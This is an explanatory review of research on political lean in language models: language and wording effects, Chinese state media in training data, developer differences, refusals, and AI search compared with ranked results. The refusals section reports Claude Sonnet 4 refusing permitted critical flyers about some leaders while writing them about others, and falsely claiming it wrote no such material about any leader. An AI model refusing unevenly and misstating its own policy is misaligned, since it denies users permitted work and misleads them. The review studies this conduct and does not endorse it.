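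Much of this may come from a shift in the English answers. Rewording the English statements moved four models' answers to the right by 0.9 to 2.5 points, which would make their Spanish answers look more left-wing by comparison. Translating a statement into German and back can also change its meaning, so these effects may be larger than those of a careful paraphrase.

The French results were more consistent. GPT-3.5 remained well to the right of its English position under every version. When the researchers switched to a different questionnaire, the IDRlabs Political Coordinates Test, they again found gaps between languages, but the gaps were different, and GPT-3.5 no longer moved right in Spanish. Supporting a claim that a model "is more right-wing in Spanish" therefore requires at least a second wording and preferably a second questionnaire.

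### Arguing back and reversing the question

Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, tested larger changes in wording. They asked nine models about 24 issues, such as the war in Ukraine, Tibet and the Kashmir dispute. They first asked each question directly, then added an argument against the model's first answer, gave arguments for both sides, reversed the question, or translated it into the languages of the countries involved. They used three wordings for each method and had another model identify the stance of each answer.

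Each of the nine models took a stance on each of the 24 issues, and in 118 of these 216 cases no method changed the stance. Grok-3-mini changed its stance on five issues and Mistral 7B on 19. No method changed any model's answer that Palestinians are oppressed or that the 2017 blockade of Qatar was unjustified. Translation changed stances more than any other method, and models tended to side with the country whose language the researchers used.

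The study's design probably makes the models look more opinionated and less consistent than they are. Alali and colleagues report that models almost always took a side, but many of their prompts ended with two options, such as "[Russia, Ukraine]". Some of the reversed questions also aren't true opposites. One pair asks whether the Palestinians are entitled to their land and whether the Israelis are entitled to theirs, and anyone who favours two states could say yes to both.

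Some of the 98 changes of stance could be chance, because the researchers used a setting that makes word choice fairly random and, in most cases, collected only three answers per method. Translation also had more chances to change the stance in disputes between countries with different languages, because it produced six prompts there instead of three.

### Item response theory and political cues

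A weakness of adding up answers is that some statements reveal much more than others. Item response theory, a statistical method also used in exam scoring, addresses this. In an exam, it estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the pupils together, so if two pupils both get seven out of ten questions right, the one who solved the harder questions can get a higher score.

In political surveys, ability becomes a position on a scale, here from liberal to conservative. The chance that someone gives a particular answer or a stronger one is:

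chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

θ is the person's position, with higher numbers more conservative. The threshold b is the position at which the chance reaches 50%. The discrimination a measures how sharply the statement separates people on either side of the threshold.

An invented statement, "Private companies should run the railways", might have b = 0 for agreement and a = 2. Someone at +0.5 would then have a 73% chance of agreeing, and someone at −0.5 would have a 27% chance. For a vague statement such as "Hard work matters", a might be only 0.2, and the same two people would have chances of 52% and 48%. Agreement with the railway statement is therefore much stronger evidence of a person's politics than agreement with the vague one, which is almost uninformative. Each level of answer has its own threshold, so "strongly agree" on the railways might have b = 1, which gives the person at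 +0.5 a 27% chance of choosing it. The software estimates θ, a and b from the answers alone, by finding the values that fit them best.

In *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, Han and Liu applied this method to four models from the US and China. They used 260 questions from the World Values Survey in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and asked each one 300 times. For some questions, they first showed the model a short passage with a liberal or conservative slant.

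Conservative passages shifted answers to the right the most in English and hardly at all in simplified Chinese. Liberal passages shifted answers to the left the most in simplified Chinese and the least in English. Traditional Chinese usually fell in between. All four models followed roughly this pattern, and the language made more difference than the model.

The passages supply facts and arguments as well as changing the tone. The liberal passage on immigration puts the yearly gain to native-born residents at $36 billion to $72 billion, while the conservative one cites a poll showing that many Western Europeans think immigration has been too high. These different kinds of evidence make it hard to compare the strength of liberal and conservative cues within a language, but they don't explain why the same passage had different effects in English and Chinese.

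The starting points might matter. If a model's Chinese answers were already more conservative than its English ones, they would have more room to move left and less to move right. The single scale also requires each question to work the same way in every language. If a model uses "strongly agree" more freely in Chinese, the software may score that tendency as a political position.

### Writing tasks in the Swedish election

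People rarely ask chatbots to fill in a survey. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2026) therefore built their test, *IssueBench*, from real conversations. They combined 3,916 writing requests, such as "write a blog about", with 212 political issues. Each issue had three versions, one neutral, one calling it "a good idea" and one calling it "a bad idea". They ran a sample of 636,000 prompts on ten models.

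With the neutral form, models took consistent stances on a wide range of issues across thousands of requests. With the two one-sided forms, users could steer the models either way on most issues, but stronger default stances were harder to overcome. One-sided requests are therefore a useful test if researchers look at which issues a model is hardest to steer on.

In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) adapted this method for Sweden's September 2026 parliamentary election. The study, led from Chalmers University of Technology, used 107 policy proposals, such as an aviation tax and a third legal gender, from three popular Swedish voting advice applications. The researchers combined the proposals with 77 writing tasks and three framings, all in Swedish, and collected 148,302 texts from six models.

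When researchers asked chatbots to argue for or against a proposal, the chatbots largely complied, according to Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026). Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral had similar profiles, while ChatGPT wrote neutral or ambivalent text more often. Grok differed most from the others, especially on migration, crime and gender.

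All six models were closer to the Social Democrats, a centre-left party, than to any of the other seven parliamentary parties. However, comparing each model with so many parties makes it more likely that some differences will appear by chance, and once Bruinsma and colleagues corrected for this, none of the differences in distance was statistically significant. The result therefore doesn't show that the models favour the Social Democrats or that they are neutral. Bruinsma and colleagues conclude that a model's preference depends on the issue and the task.

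### What survives rewording

Changing the wording or language of a political questionnaire usually doesn't change the general direction of a model's answers. In Levy Yeyati and colleagues' main test, all five models stayed on the economic left in all three languages. Aldahoul and colleagues asked models to answer as if they were American voters, judges or members of Congress, and reached broadly the same conclusions when they dropped these roles or changed the wording.

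The lean may still come partly from the questionnaires. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave models a Swiss voting advice questionnaire and then asked them to vote in 48 real Swiss referendums. On the questionnaire, eight leading models agreed slightly more with the left-wing Social Democrats than with Die Mitte, a centrist party. In the referendums, they agreed more with Die Mitte, by 22 percentage points. A model's position on the questionnaire didn't predict how it voted.

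Barmettler attributes the difference to models being progressive about abstract ideas and cautious about real decisions. But the questionnaire came with arguments for and against each proposal, while the main referendum test supplied only a short official summary, so the questionnaire was in one way less abstract. The referendums also covered different policies and allowed only yes or no answers. Some models tended strongly to answer no. Grok rejected 94% of the proposals, at about the same rate whether yes was the progressive or the conservative choice. On a set of mostly left-wing proposals, that tendency would have looked like a right-wing lean.

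Large differences between models can persist when questions are reworded. Barmettler cites a finding by Sakhawat and colleagues that the choice of model explained over 90% of the variance in scores and phrasing under 2%. Amayuelas and colleagues found 88% of the variance within the same model, topic and language, but that figure describes single passages, measured against each model's own arguments. A questionnaire score combines dozens of answers, so many accidents of wording cancel out. When models have similar scores, rewording could still change their order. GPT-4o and Mistral Large were only 0.06 points apart on the social axis in English, which is far too close to rank them.

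Strong stances on particular issues, such as the blockade of Qatar, persist when the question is reworded. The results that depend most clearly on the test used are exact political coordinates, small gaps between languages, apparent centrism in very small models, and taking sides when the prompt allows no other answer. Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that a model has a set of response patterns that vary with the role and instructions it receives, rather than a single ideology.

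## Why does the language of a question change the answer?

The best-supported explanation is that models learn from different text in each language. Governments write a good deal of that text and some suppress criticism, so it doesn't simply reflect what speakers of the language think. A model's developer also affects its answers, sometimes more than the language does. Models can refuse a request about one country that they accept about another. Most of the evidence concerns governments and political leaders rather than conceptual questions.

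### Chinese state media in the training data

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced Chinese state media from the web into training data and then into models' answers. They argue that a government can influence a model it doesn't regulate, perhaps without meaning to, by filling the web with text that developers later collect. Five of their six studies concern China, and the last compares 37 other countries.

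They began with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media: 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches "Xi Jinping Thought". They then searched for this text in the roughly 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open collection of web pages for training models.

To find copies, they compared sequences of five consecutive words using cosine similarity, the measure that Luo and colleagues applied to search results. They counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match. Even a complete copy can score low, because web pages also contain menus and adverts. Suppose an article has 100 different five-word sequences, and a page that reprints it in full has 400. If no sequence repeats, the score is 100 / √(100 × 400) = 0.5. If the page had 2,500 sequences, it would score 0.2.

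About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3.28% to 23.98% matched, depending on the leader or institution. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate.

Waight and colleagues found that the matches outnumber documents with text copied from Chinese Wikipedia by 12 to 1 when both are searched for in the same way. They also report a ratio of 41 to 1, but that is a less fair comparison because it counts copies found anywhere on the web against only the pages on Wikipedia's own site. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the copied text.

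Commercial developers rarely reveal their training data, so the researchers tested models for signs of it. They picked the 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated media from other Chinese web text, and gave models the first ten words of each. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and almost 10% of these phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. This is good evidence that the models' training data included state-coordinated media, but it doesn't show how much, because the researchers chose the most distinctive phrases.

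### Four answers to "Is China an autocracy?"

A model could memorise a slogan without its other answers changing. To find out whether state media changes them, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese. They made three versions:

- One read news articles that the government had scripted.
- One read news that the state controlled but had not scripted, matched to the scripted articles by topic and date.
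- One read ordinary Chinese web pages from CulturaX, without the state-coordinated ones.

The researchers trained each version on up to 64,000 extra documents, then gave it the same post-training in English. They asked every version 144 questions about China in Chinese, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. If the extra training had made no difference, the new answers would have been judged more favourable about half the time. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, they were judged more favourable almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but by less.

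Here is how the four models answered "Is China an autocracy?" in Chinese:

| Extra pretraining | Answer, in summary |
| --- | --- |
| None | Yes. The central government holds concentrated power. |
| Ordinary web pages | Yes. China is a unitary state, and the Communist Party leads its government. |
| State-controlled news, not scripted | No. China is a unitary socialist state with a hybrid system that separates party and government. |
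| Scripted news | No. China is a democracy, because its socialist system reflects "people's democracy". |

This example comes closer to a conceptual question than any other in this research. The model trained on scripted news generates praise for the government and uses "democracy" in a sense that many people outside China would reject. Gallie argued that people use the word in rival senses, and the training text seems to have determined which sense the model used.

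Waight and colleagues say the third model's answer describes China as a hybrid, but it begins by denying that China is an autocracy. Its claim about separating party and government is also hard to reconcile with the Communist Party's control of the state. Both kinds of state news therefore changed the answer from "yes" to "no", although this is only one question, which the researchers chose as an illustration.

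The experiment probably exaggerates what happens in a commercial model. The Chinese news came at the end of pretraining, and later text tends to influence a model more than earlier text. Llama 2 had also been trained on very little Chinese before then, so the news made up a larger share of its Chinese text. But the experiment is still the most direct evidence of a cause, because it is the only one of the six studies in which the researchers changed the training text.

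### From one language to 37 countries

If commercial models learned from the same kind of text, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages and translated the answers so that raters couldn't tell the original language. Nine research assistants then chose the answer in each pair that was more positive about its subject. They chose the one originally in Chinese 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time for other questions, which is about what guessing would produce.

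The 75.3% figure measures how often the Chinese answer seemed more favourable, but not by how much. It could be high even if every Chinese answer were only slightly warmer in tone.

The researchers extended the test to GPT-4o and two Claude models, using models as judges. The larger model from each company showed a bigger gap. The Chinese answer won 84.0% of comparisons for GPT-4o and 72.6% for GPT-3.5, and 88.2% for Claude Opus and 68.8% for Claude Sonnet. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for the UK or the US, so the models weren't just more complimentary about everything in Chinese.

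The gap also appeared when the researchers used real people's questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, taken from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, and from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. In a wider sample of political conversations in Chinese from WildChat, half the users wanted text for things like school essays and work tasks, and another 30% wanted information or opinions. A slanted account of a political idea may therefore reach more people through a school essay than through a direct question.

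This evidence does not separate the effect of state media from that of other Chinese writing, which might favour China anyway. The Llama 2 experiment helps to separate them, because scripted news had a larger effect than other state-controlled news on the same topics. Censorship is harder to study this way, because it removes critical text that would otherwise have been in a model's training data.

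The last study tested whether the pattern extends beyond China. It covered 37 countries, including Vietnam, Turkey, Poland and Sweden, that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their official language. This criterion excludes Arabic, English, French and Spanish, because too many countries contribute text in those languages. Waight and colleagues asked four models about each country's leaders and institutions in English and in the local language, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index.

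In countries with less press freedom, the local-language answers tended to be more favourable to the government than the English ones. In countries with the freest press, there was little difference, or the local-language answers were slightly more critical. The trend didn't appear when the researchers asked about the US and China in the same languages, but it remained when they compared the local-language answers with Spanish or Chinese ones instead of English.

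But this is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from freer ones in many other ways. Waight and colleagues accept that each of their studies could have another explanation, but argue that state media best explains all six results. They also acknowledge that they captured only part of the Chinese state's influence on the media, so 1.64% is probably an underestimate. They could not compare a commercial model with a copy trained without state media.

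The researchers expect an institution to influence models most when it publishes a lot, repeats the same phrases, and writes in a language that has little other training text and that few people use elsewhere. In a smaller test using countries' vaccination schedules, they found signs that public health bodies influence models too. They mention religious denominations as another possibility but didn't test any. If they are right, a large Buddhist organisation that publishes in Vietnamese could affect models' explanations of karma in Vietnamese much more than an English-language publisher could affect those in English.

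### Does the gap remain in newer models?

Most of the models in those tests were already old when the paper appeared in May 2026, so the team repeated three of the studies on newer ones. In the *Model Audit* on their website, all nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Those models have since been superseded too, but the result makes it unlikely that the gap was limited to early chatbots.

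Messing, one of the researchers, reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers in the local language, where −1 would be a perfect negative correlation. Messing counts 38 countries, perhaps including China, which the *Cross-National Audit* plots as a reference point alongside the other 37.

Messing also reports that newer models have memorised far more state media, but that comparison is less secure. According to *Memorization Evidence*, the newer models received an extra instruction to continue the text without comment, and they could write up to four times as much. The scoring used the best match anywhere in the reply, so longer replies had more chances to match. Larger models generally memorise more, but the test set-up probably accounts for part of the increase.

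### Do models work through English?

The evidence suggests that models share some of their knowledge across languages, but not all of it. Training a model on Chinese news would therefore probably change its Chinese answers most and its answers in other languages less. The news would change only the Chinese answers if the model kept separate knowledge for every language, and would change answers in every language equally if the model did all its reasoning in one common form and translated at the end.

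In the Llama 2 experiment, scripted news in simplified Chinese had its strongest effect on answers in simplified Chinese, followed by traditional Chinese, Japanese and Korean, in that order. English answers also changed.

Waight and colleagues link this order to shared tokens. A model stores one list of numbers for each token, whatever language the token appears in. The Chinese word for "democracy", 民主, is also the first half of the Japanese word, 民主主義. If training on Chinese news changes the numbers for those two characters, it also changes the model's starting point for the Japanese word. Vietnamese has the same word but spells it "dân chủ" in Latin letters, so the change can't spread this way. Shared tokens can't be the whole explanation, though, because English has hardly any in common with Chinese.

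One possible link is that models represent many ideas in a form that several languages share. Luo and colleagues went further and suggested that ChatGPT "thinks" in English. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, have tested versions of this idea.

A model processes text in a series of layers, and researchers can estimate which word it would produce if it stopped at any of them. In *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), cited by Waight and colleagues, Wendler and colleagues did this with Llama 2. When the model translated a French word into Chinese, the English word often appeared in the middle layers before the Chinese one appeared near the end. Wendler and colleagues concluded that the model's internal concepts lie closer to English than to other languages, which is a weaker claim than that it translates everything into English.

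*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "The opposite of small is" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the internal features for "small" and "opposite" were the same in all three languages, while other features controlled the language of the reply. When researchers replaced "small" with "hot" inside the model, it gave the word for "cold" in each language. English was still something like the default output language.

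These experiments concern single words with agreed meanings, so they don't show that a model has one account of liberalism that it translates into every language, let alone that this account is Anglo-American. If all the relevant knowledge passed through English, the same question about Xi Jinping would get much the same answer in English and Chinese.

Partial sharing might also help explain why Weeber and colleagues' English training carried over almost completely to German, French, Spanish and Italian. Those languages share an alphabet and many word fragments with English, and English is the language closest to the models' internal concepts. Waight and colleagues trained in Chinese, which has neither advantage. But the two groups used different models and training methods, so this is only a plausible explanation.

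### Who built the model

The text available in a language can't explain why two models give different answers to the same question in that language. The largest comparison of developers, *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl et al., *npj Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), tested 19 models from the US, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East on 3,991 political figures, using whichever of the six official UN languages each model supported.

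The researchers gave each model an ordinary request, such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." In a new conversation, they showed the same model its own description and asked it to rate what the writer probably thought of the person, from "very negative" to "very positive". They also labelled the people using 61 tags, such as support for the European Union or opposition to the United States, and averaged the ratings for each tag.

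In a comparison of Chinese models answering in Chinese with American models answering in English, the figures the American models favoured most were mainly Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while those the Chinese models favoured most were mainly Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. The two groups differed in both language and developer, so the comparison doesn't show how much either contributed.

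Comparisons within one country are more useful because the language stays the same. In English, Google's Gemini was more favourable than xAI's Grok to figures associated with equality and the environment, while Grok was more favourable to those associated with national sovereignty. In Chinese, Alibaba's Qwen gave higher ratings than Baidu's Wenxiaoyan to figures who sided with the US and Europe. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu builds for the Chinese market while Alibaba also competes abroad.

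The researchers didn't try to identify which of the developers' decisions caused the differences. The companies might have selected different training text or used different post-training. Each model also rated its own descriptions, which weakens the method. If one model rates a mildly critical text "neutral" and another rates it "negative", the models will seem to differ in bias even when their descriptions are alike. The regional comparison is even less reliable for the Arab countries, which had only two models, both fairly small.

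These differences don't contradict Amayuelas and colleagues' finding that language matters more than the model, because their method removes many of the differences between models. Lim and Röttger found that whether language or the developer's country mattered more depended on the subject. Language had the larger effect on many issues related to China, such as Xi Jinping's approach to governance, while the developer's country had the larger effect on most issues related to the US, such as American influence in Latin America.

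One explanation is that Chinese state media puts more effort into controlling how people write about China's leaders than how they write about Latin America. Lim and Röttger can't test this with their data, and they describe their results on developers as descriptive because they couldn't separate the effect of a model's origin from the effect of the text it was trained on.

Comparing a model's answers across languages can be misleading on its own, because the model may favour the same side in both. In the *Model Audit*, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the model most favourable to China in both Chinese and English. Its odds of giving the more favourable answer were about 40 times the average model's, so its answer would be more favourable than an average model's about 98% of the time. But its Chinese answers about China were more favourable than its English ones only 59% of the time, a figure that taken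 alone makes it look unusually even-handed. The difference was small because its English answers already favoured China strongly and included the official phrase "whole-process people's democracy".

### Refusals

Developers can also make a model avoid a subject. Lim and Röttger note that DeepSeek at first answered questions about Tiananmen Square candidly but later refused them. Its training text probably hadn't changed so quickly, so a deliberate restriction is the more likely cause. *Chinese AI Models Refuse or Distort Political Questions* (2026) describes research by Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu, who tested four Chinese models and five Western ones on 145 questions. The Chinese models refused political questions or distorted the answers far more often than the Western ones.

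Western models can be selective too. The most detailed evidence is the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post on its platforms, and one of the ten models it tested is Meta's own. It asked about leaders and institutions in five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). These are the refusal rates:

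| Request | Places without enforced laws | Places with enforced laws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Write a critical protest flyer or limerick | 14% | 34% |
| Give a yes-or-no opinion | 41% | 41% |
| Justify violence or depict it in satire | 94% | 92% |

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a flyer against Donald Trump in all five attempts but refused every request for one against Xi Jinping, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or the king of Thailand. Some refusals included the false claim that it didn't write such material about any political leader. Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests for flyers and limericks, so this difference in refusals isn't inevitable.

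The Oversight Board says it can't determine the cause. A model might have learned from its training text that criticising the Thai king is dangerous, or post-training might have made it cautious about protests in authoritarian states. Speech laws alone don't explain the pattern, because Taiwan protects free speech but had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests for critical material about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other four places without enforced speech laws. Perhaps models treat anything close to a dispute with Beijing as sensitive.

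The Board sent all its prompts in English from an Australian internet address. Its study shows that refusals depend on the country a prompt asks about, but it did not test whether they depend on the prompt's language.

Lim and Röttger's figures do allow a comparison between languages. On issues related to China, these are the shares of requests that each model refused:

| Model | English | Chinese |
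| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini (US) | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Llama 3.3 (US) | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | 0.5% | 3.7% |
| Qwen 3 (China) | 1.7% | 5.3% |

The two Chinese models refused more often in Chinese, while the American models' refusal rates hardly changed. But refusals were too rare to explain much of the shift in favour of China. DeepSeek's refusals rose by only about 3 percentage points in Chinese, while its critical answers fell by 19 points.

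Refusals can still distort comparisons between languages. In the original studies, Waight and colleagues let the judge compare a refusal with a full answer, and the refusal usually lost. In the repeat tests, they dropped every question that a model refused in either language. That removed 22.5% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's questions in the *Model Audit*. In the *Cross-National Audit*, it removed 33.6% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's questions and 2.5% of GPT-5.5's. If the dropped questions were the most sensitive ones, the remaining answers could make the gap between languages look smaller or larger than it is.

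## How do chatbot answers differ from ranked search results today?

AI search mostly cites different pages from the ones a search engine ranks highest, and it combines them into one answer that can change from one try to the next. It is much less clear whether those answers are more one-sided than a page of links. Researchers have run several large audits, comparing how different systems respond to the same queries, but most of the queries were about facts, shopping or elections. None of these audits repeats Luo and colleagues' 2023 comparison of definitions across languages.

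### From a list to an answer

Someone who searches for "Is socialism good?" might get a think tank's attack on socialism, a party's defence of it and an encyclopedia entry. The reader can see that the pages disagree and has to decide whom to believe. An AI answer combines such pages into one response, which saves time, but the reader can't tell which disagreements the system settled.

*Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) compared Google's ranked results with five AI search systems. One test used yes-or-no questions from real ChatGPT conversations. An LLM judge labeled each AI answer, and each of Google's top ten results, as affirmative, negative or mixed. All ten Google results had the same label for only 16% of the questions, while the AI answers took one side 74% of the time.

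The 16% figure makes the web look more divided than it is. If each result independently had an 83% chance of giving the usual answer, all ten would give it only about 16% of the time. The judge also saw only each result's title, address and short extract, and many extracts probably don't answer the question.

The AI answers were also unstable. When the researchers repeated the questions five minutes later, with randomness set as low as each system allowed, 9% to 27% of the labels changed. One of Google's AI Overviews denied that the Spanish province of Soria borders Navarre, and the next one, five minutes later, said that it does.

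### Where a view can drop out

A view can disappear at several points between the question and the answer. For example, someone who asks Google about liberalism may not see the socialist criticism that liberal rights mean little to people without money.

The wording of a query affects whether Google shows an AI answer. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending American queries in March and April 2026. Google showed an Overview for 64.7% of questions but only 9.5% of other queries, so "What is liberalism?" is much more likely to produce one than "liberalism". The rate for political queries was 7.5%, and Xu and colleagues suspect that Google holds Overviews back on political subjects.

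However, *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that an Overview appeared for 93.8% of questions asking what a particular politician is known for, but only 8.1% of trending queries on any subject. How new a topic is therefore seems to matter more than whether it is political. The user's location also matters. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) found Overviews in 229 countries in 2025, but not in France, Turkey, Iran, China or Cuba.

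Next, the system retrieves pages. The socialist criticism can't enter the answer through retrieval if it appears mainly in another language or on sites the system can't use. Grossman and colleagues found 21 well-known publishers, including the BBC, Reuters and *Nature*, that Google's results and Overviews both cited but Gemini never did, because the publishers block the crawler that would let Gemini use their pages. Some systems often don't search at all. When Kirsten and colleagues made search optional for GPT-4o, it cited an average of one link for every four queries and otherwise relied on what it had learned in training.

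Retrieval can also be worse in some languages. In *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers to mental health questions in seven languages, ChatGPT cited an average of 17.5 sources in English and 4.3 in Twi, a language of Ghana. It cited none in a third of its Twi answers and 23% of its Japanese ones. Perplexity, an AI search product, cited about the same number in all seven languages.

The system then selects passages for the model to read, and the model writes the answer. Overviews average 83 words, so a criticism that takes up the last section of an encyclopedia entry may get half a sentence or be left out.

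Finally, the system attaches citations, which can mislead readers about what went into the answer. An answer can link to a socialist magazine without including the magazine's argument, and a cited page may not support the claim it is attached to. Xu and colleagues split the Overviews into 98,020 separate claims and had a model check them against the cited pages. The model found support for 89% of the claims, a contradiction or conflict for 4.1%, and neither for 7.0%. The check left out YouTube and social media, which supplied at least an eighth of the citations, so those sources may support some of the 7.0%.

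### How much the sources overlap

Researchers usually compare two lists of sources with Jaccard overlap:

overlap = number of sites in both lists / number of sites in at least one list

The score is 0 if the lists have nothing in common and 1 if they contain the same sites. Take two invented lists of ten sites for "What is liberalism?":

| Where the site appears | Sites | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
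| Both lists | Wikipedia, Britannica, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy | 3 |
| Google's results only | A dictionary, a history site, a newspaper, a political party, a think tank, Reddit, Quora | 7 |
| AI answer only | Two universities, a magazine, a study guide, a museum, a blog, a video site | 7 |

Two lists of ten sites that share three contain 17 different sites, so their overlap is 3 / 17, or 0.18. If they shared five, the overlap would be 5 / 15, or 0.33. A score of a third means that half of each list is the same. The measure doesn't account for the order of the sites or for different pages that make the same argument.

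Grossman and colleagues sent 11,500 queries to Google in December 2025 and the same queries to Gemini 2.5 Flash with search switched on. They measured overlap by exact web page, which gives lower scores than comparing whole sites. The 1,000 debate questions among the queries, such as "Should LGBT rights be protected by law?", are the closest to conceptual questions.

| Comparison | All queries | Debate questions |
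| --- | --- | --- |
| Google's results and AI Overviews | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Google's results and Gemini | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| AI Overviews and Gemini | 0.11 | 0.10 |

Random variation between runs doesn't explain scores this low. When the researchers ran 100 of the queries twice, the overlap between the two runs was 0.78 for Google's results, 0.66 for Overviews and 0.46 for Gemini.

But conventional search engines also overlap little with each other. The researchers compared Google with Bing, using a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to the top of the lists. Google and Bing scored 0.14, lower than the 0.23 for Google's results and its own AI Overviews. So using different sources is not by itself evidence that an AI answer is slanted.

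Small changes in wording, such as changing "what is" to "what's" or adding a question mark, also affected Overviews most. On the same measure, the sources in Overviews scored 0.49 between the edited and original queries, and 0.69 between two runs of an unchanged query. Google's results scored 0.74 and 0.86.

*Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher overlap of 68% between Google's results and Overviews. The study compared the 100 sites that each system cited most often across 11,000 real search queries, 1,000 for each of 11 topics including religion and politics. The 68% is compatible with the 0.18 because two systems can both rely heavily on Wikipedia and Reddit but cite different pages for any given question. By the same measure, GPT-4o-mini with web search overlapped with Google's results by only 25%.

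The lowest overlap figures come from shopping queries. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Shift*, put 1,000 queries such as "Top 10 most reliable smartphones" to four AI systems and compared the sites they cited with Google's top ten. The average overlap ranged from 4.0% for GPT-4o to 15.2% for Perplexity. In Grossman and colleagues' data, too, Google's results and Overviews overlapped least on queries typed into Amazon (0.08). We can learn little about ideology from these figures, because hundreds of sites review smartphones, while a few encyclopedias dominate the results for "What is Buddhism?".

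In another, potentially more relevant experiment, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o rank products using extracts from web pages, then swapped the names of two products throughout and asked it to rank them again. Well-known products moved by an average of 2.6 places and obscure ones by 4.6. Shuffling the extracts moved the products almost as far (2.3 and 4.2 places), so much of the difference may just be that rankings of obscure products are less stable. The difference could also mean that the model relied more on its training for well-known products, in which case its account of liberalism might depend less on the pages it retrieves than its account of an obscure sect.

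### What kinds of sources the answers use

A chatbot with web search tends to cite encyclopedias, whereas Google's results include many more posts by ordinary people. In Huang and colleagues' data, encyclopedias and other reference sites made up 27% of GPT-4o-mini's citations, compared with about 10% of the sources in Google's results and Overviews. Social media and forums made up 13.4% of Google's results, 8.5% of citations in Overviews and 0.1% of GPT-4o-mini's citations. On religion, Overviews cited the question-and-answer site Quora for 21% of queries. Overviews can therefore draw on believers' own accounts, although nobody has checked how much of those accounts ends up in the answers.

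Researchers disagree about whether AI search uses more or less credible sources than ordinary search. Aral and colleagues ran 12,000 queries in 2024 and again in 2025, and found that AI search cited more low-credibility sources. Xu and colleagues found the opposite in 2026. Sites in AI Overviews had an average credibility score of 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.61 for sites on the first page of results.

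The two groups used different queries, years and ratings. Xu and colleagues counted about 32 links per results page, so their comparison covers much more than the usual ten results. Facebook's score of 0.41 lowers the average for any page with many Facebook links. Their ratings covered only 60% of the links in Overviews and 49% of the other links. I don't think either result is conclusive for conceptual questions, because the ratings were designed for news sites and many of the best pages on liberalism or Buddhism aren't on news sites.

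The evidence on political lean has the same problem. Aral and colleagues report that AI search cites fewer left-leaning sources and more right-leaning and centrist ones than ordinary search does. They took these labels from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates publishers. An answer that cites a right-leaning newspaper for the date of an election isn't right-leaning, so the result is more about which publishers get linked than about the content of the answers. They also found that, in every category of query, the text of AI answers varied less than the text of ordinary results.

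### Taking sides on controversial questions

On the debate questions, 33.4% of Overviews and 5.6% of Gemini's answers began by answering yes or no. Grossman and colleagues were surprised to see such answers to questions about whether to reform immigration laws, restrict meat to limit global warming, or use robots in the military.

A list of links can't open with "yes" the way a chatbot answer can. The top result may argue for one side, but the reader can see who published it and that nine other results follow. The 33.4% figure is therefore one of the more important findings for questions that ask for a judgment of an idea, such as "Is socialism good?". It matters less for "What is socialism?", which has no yes-or-no answer.

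The figure doesn't measure political lean, though, because the researchers don't report how often the answers sided with the left or the right. They also accept that an answer beginning with "yes" may go on to give both sides. Some of the questions have an answer that most people would accept. For example, saying "yes" to legal protection for LGBT rights is less controversial than saying "yes" to a country restricting meat. Since Google makes both products, Gemini's much lower rate shows that a search-based answer doesn't have to open with a verdict.

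### What changes in the writing

Search also makes a model's answers sound less tentative. Huang and colleagues found that words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" made up 2.5% of GPT-4o-mini's words without search and 1.5% with search. The share in Overviews was 1.0%.

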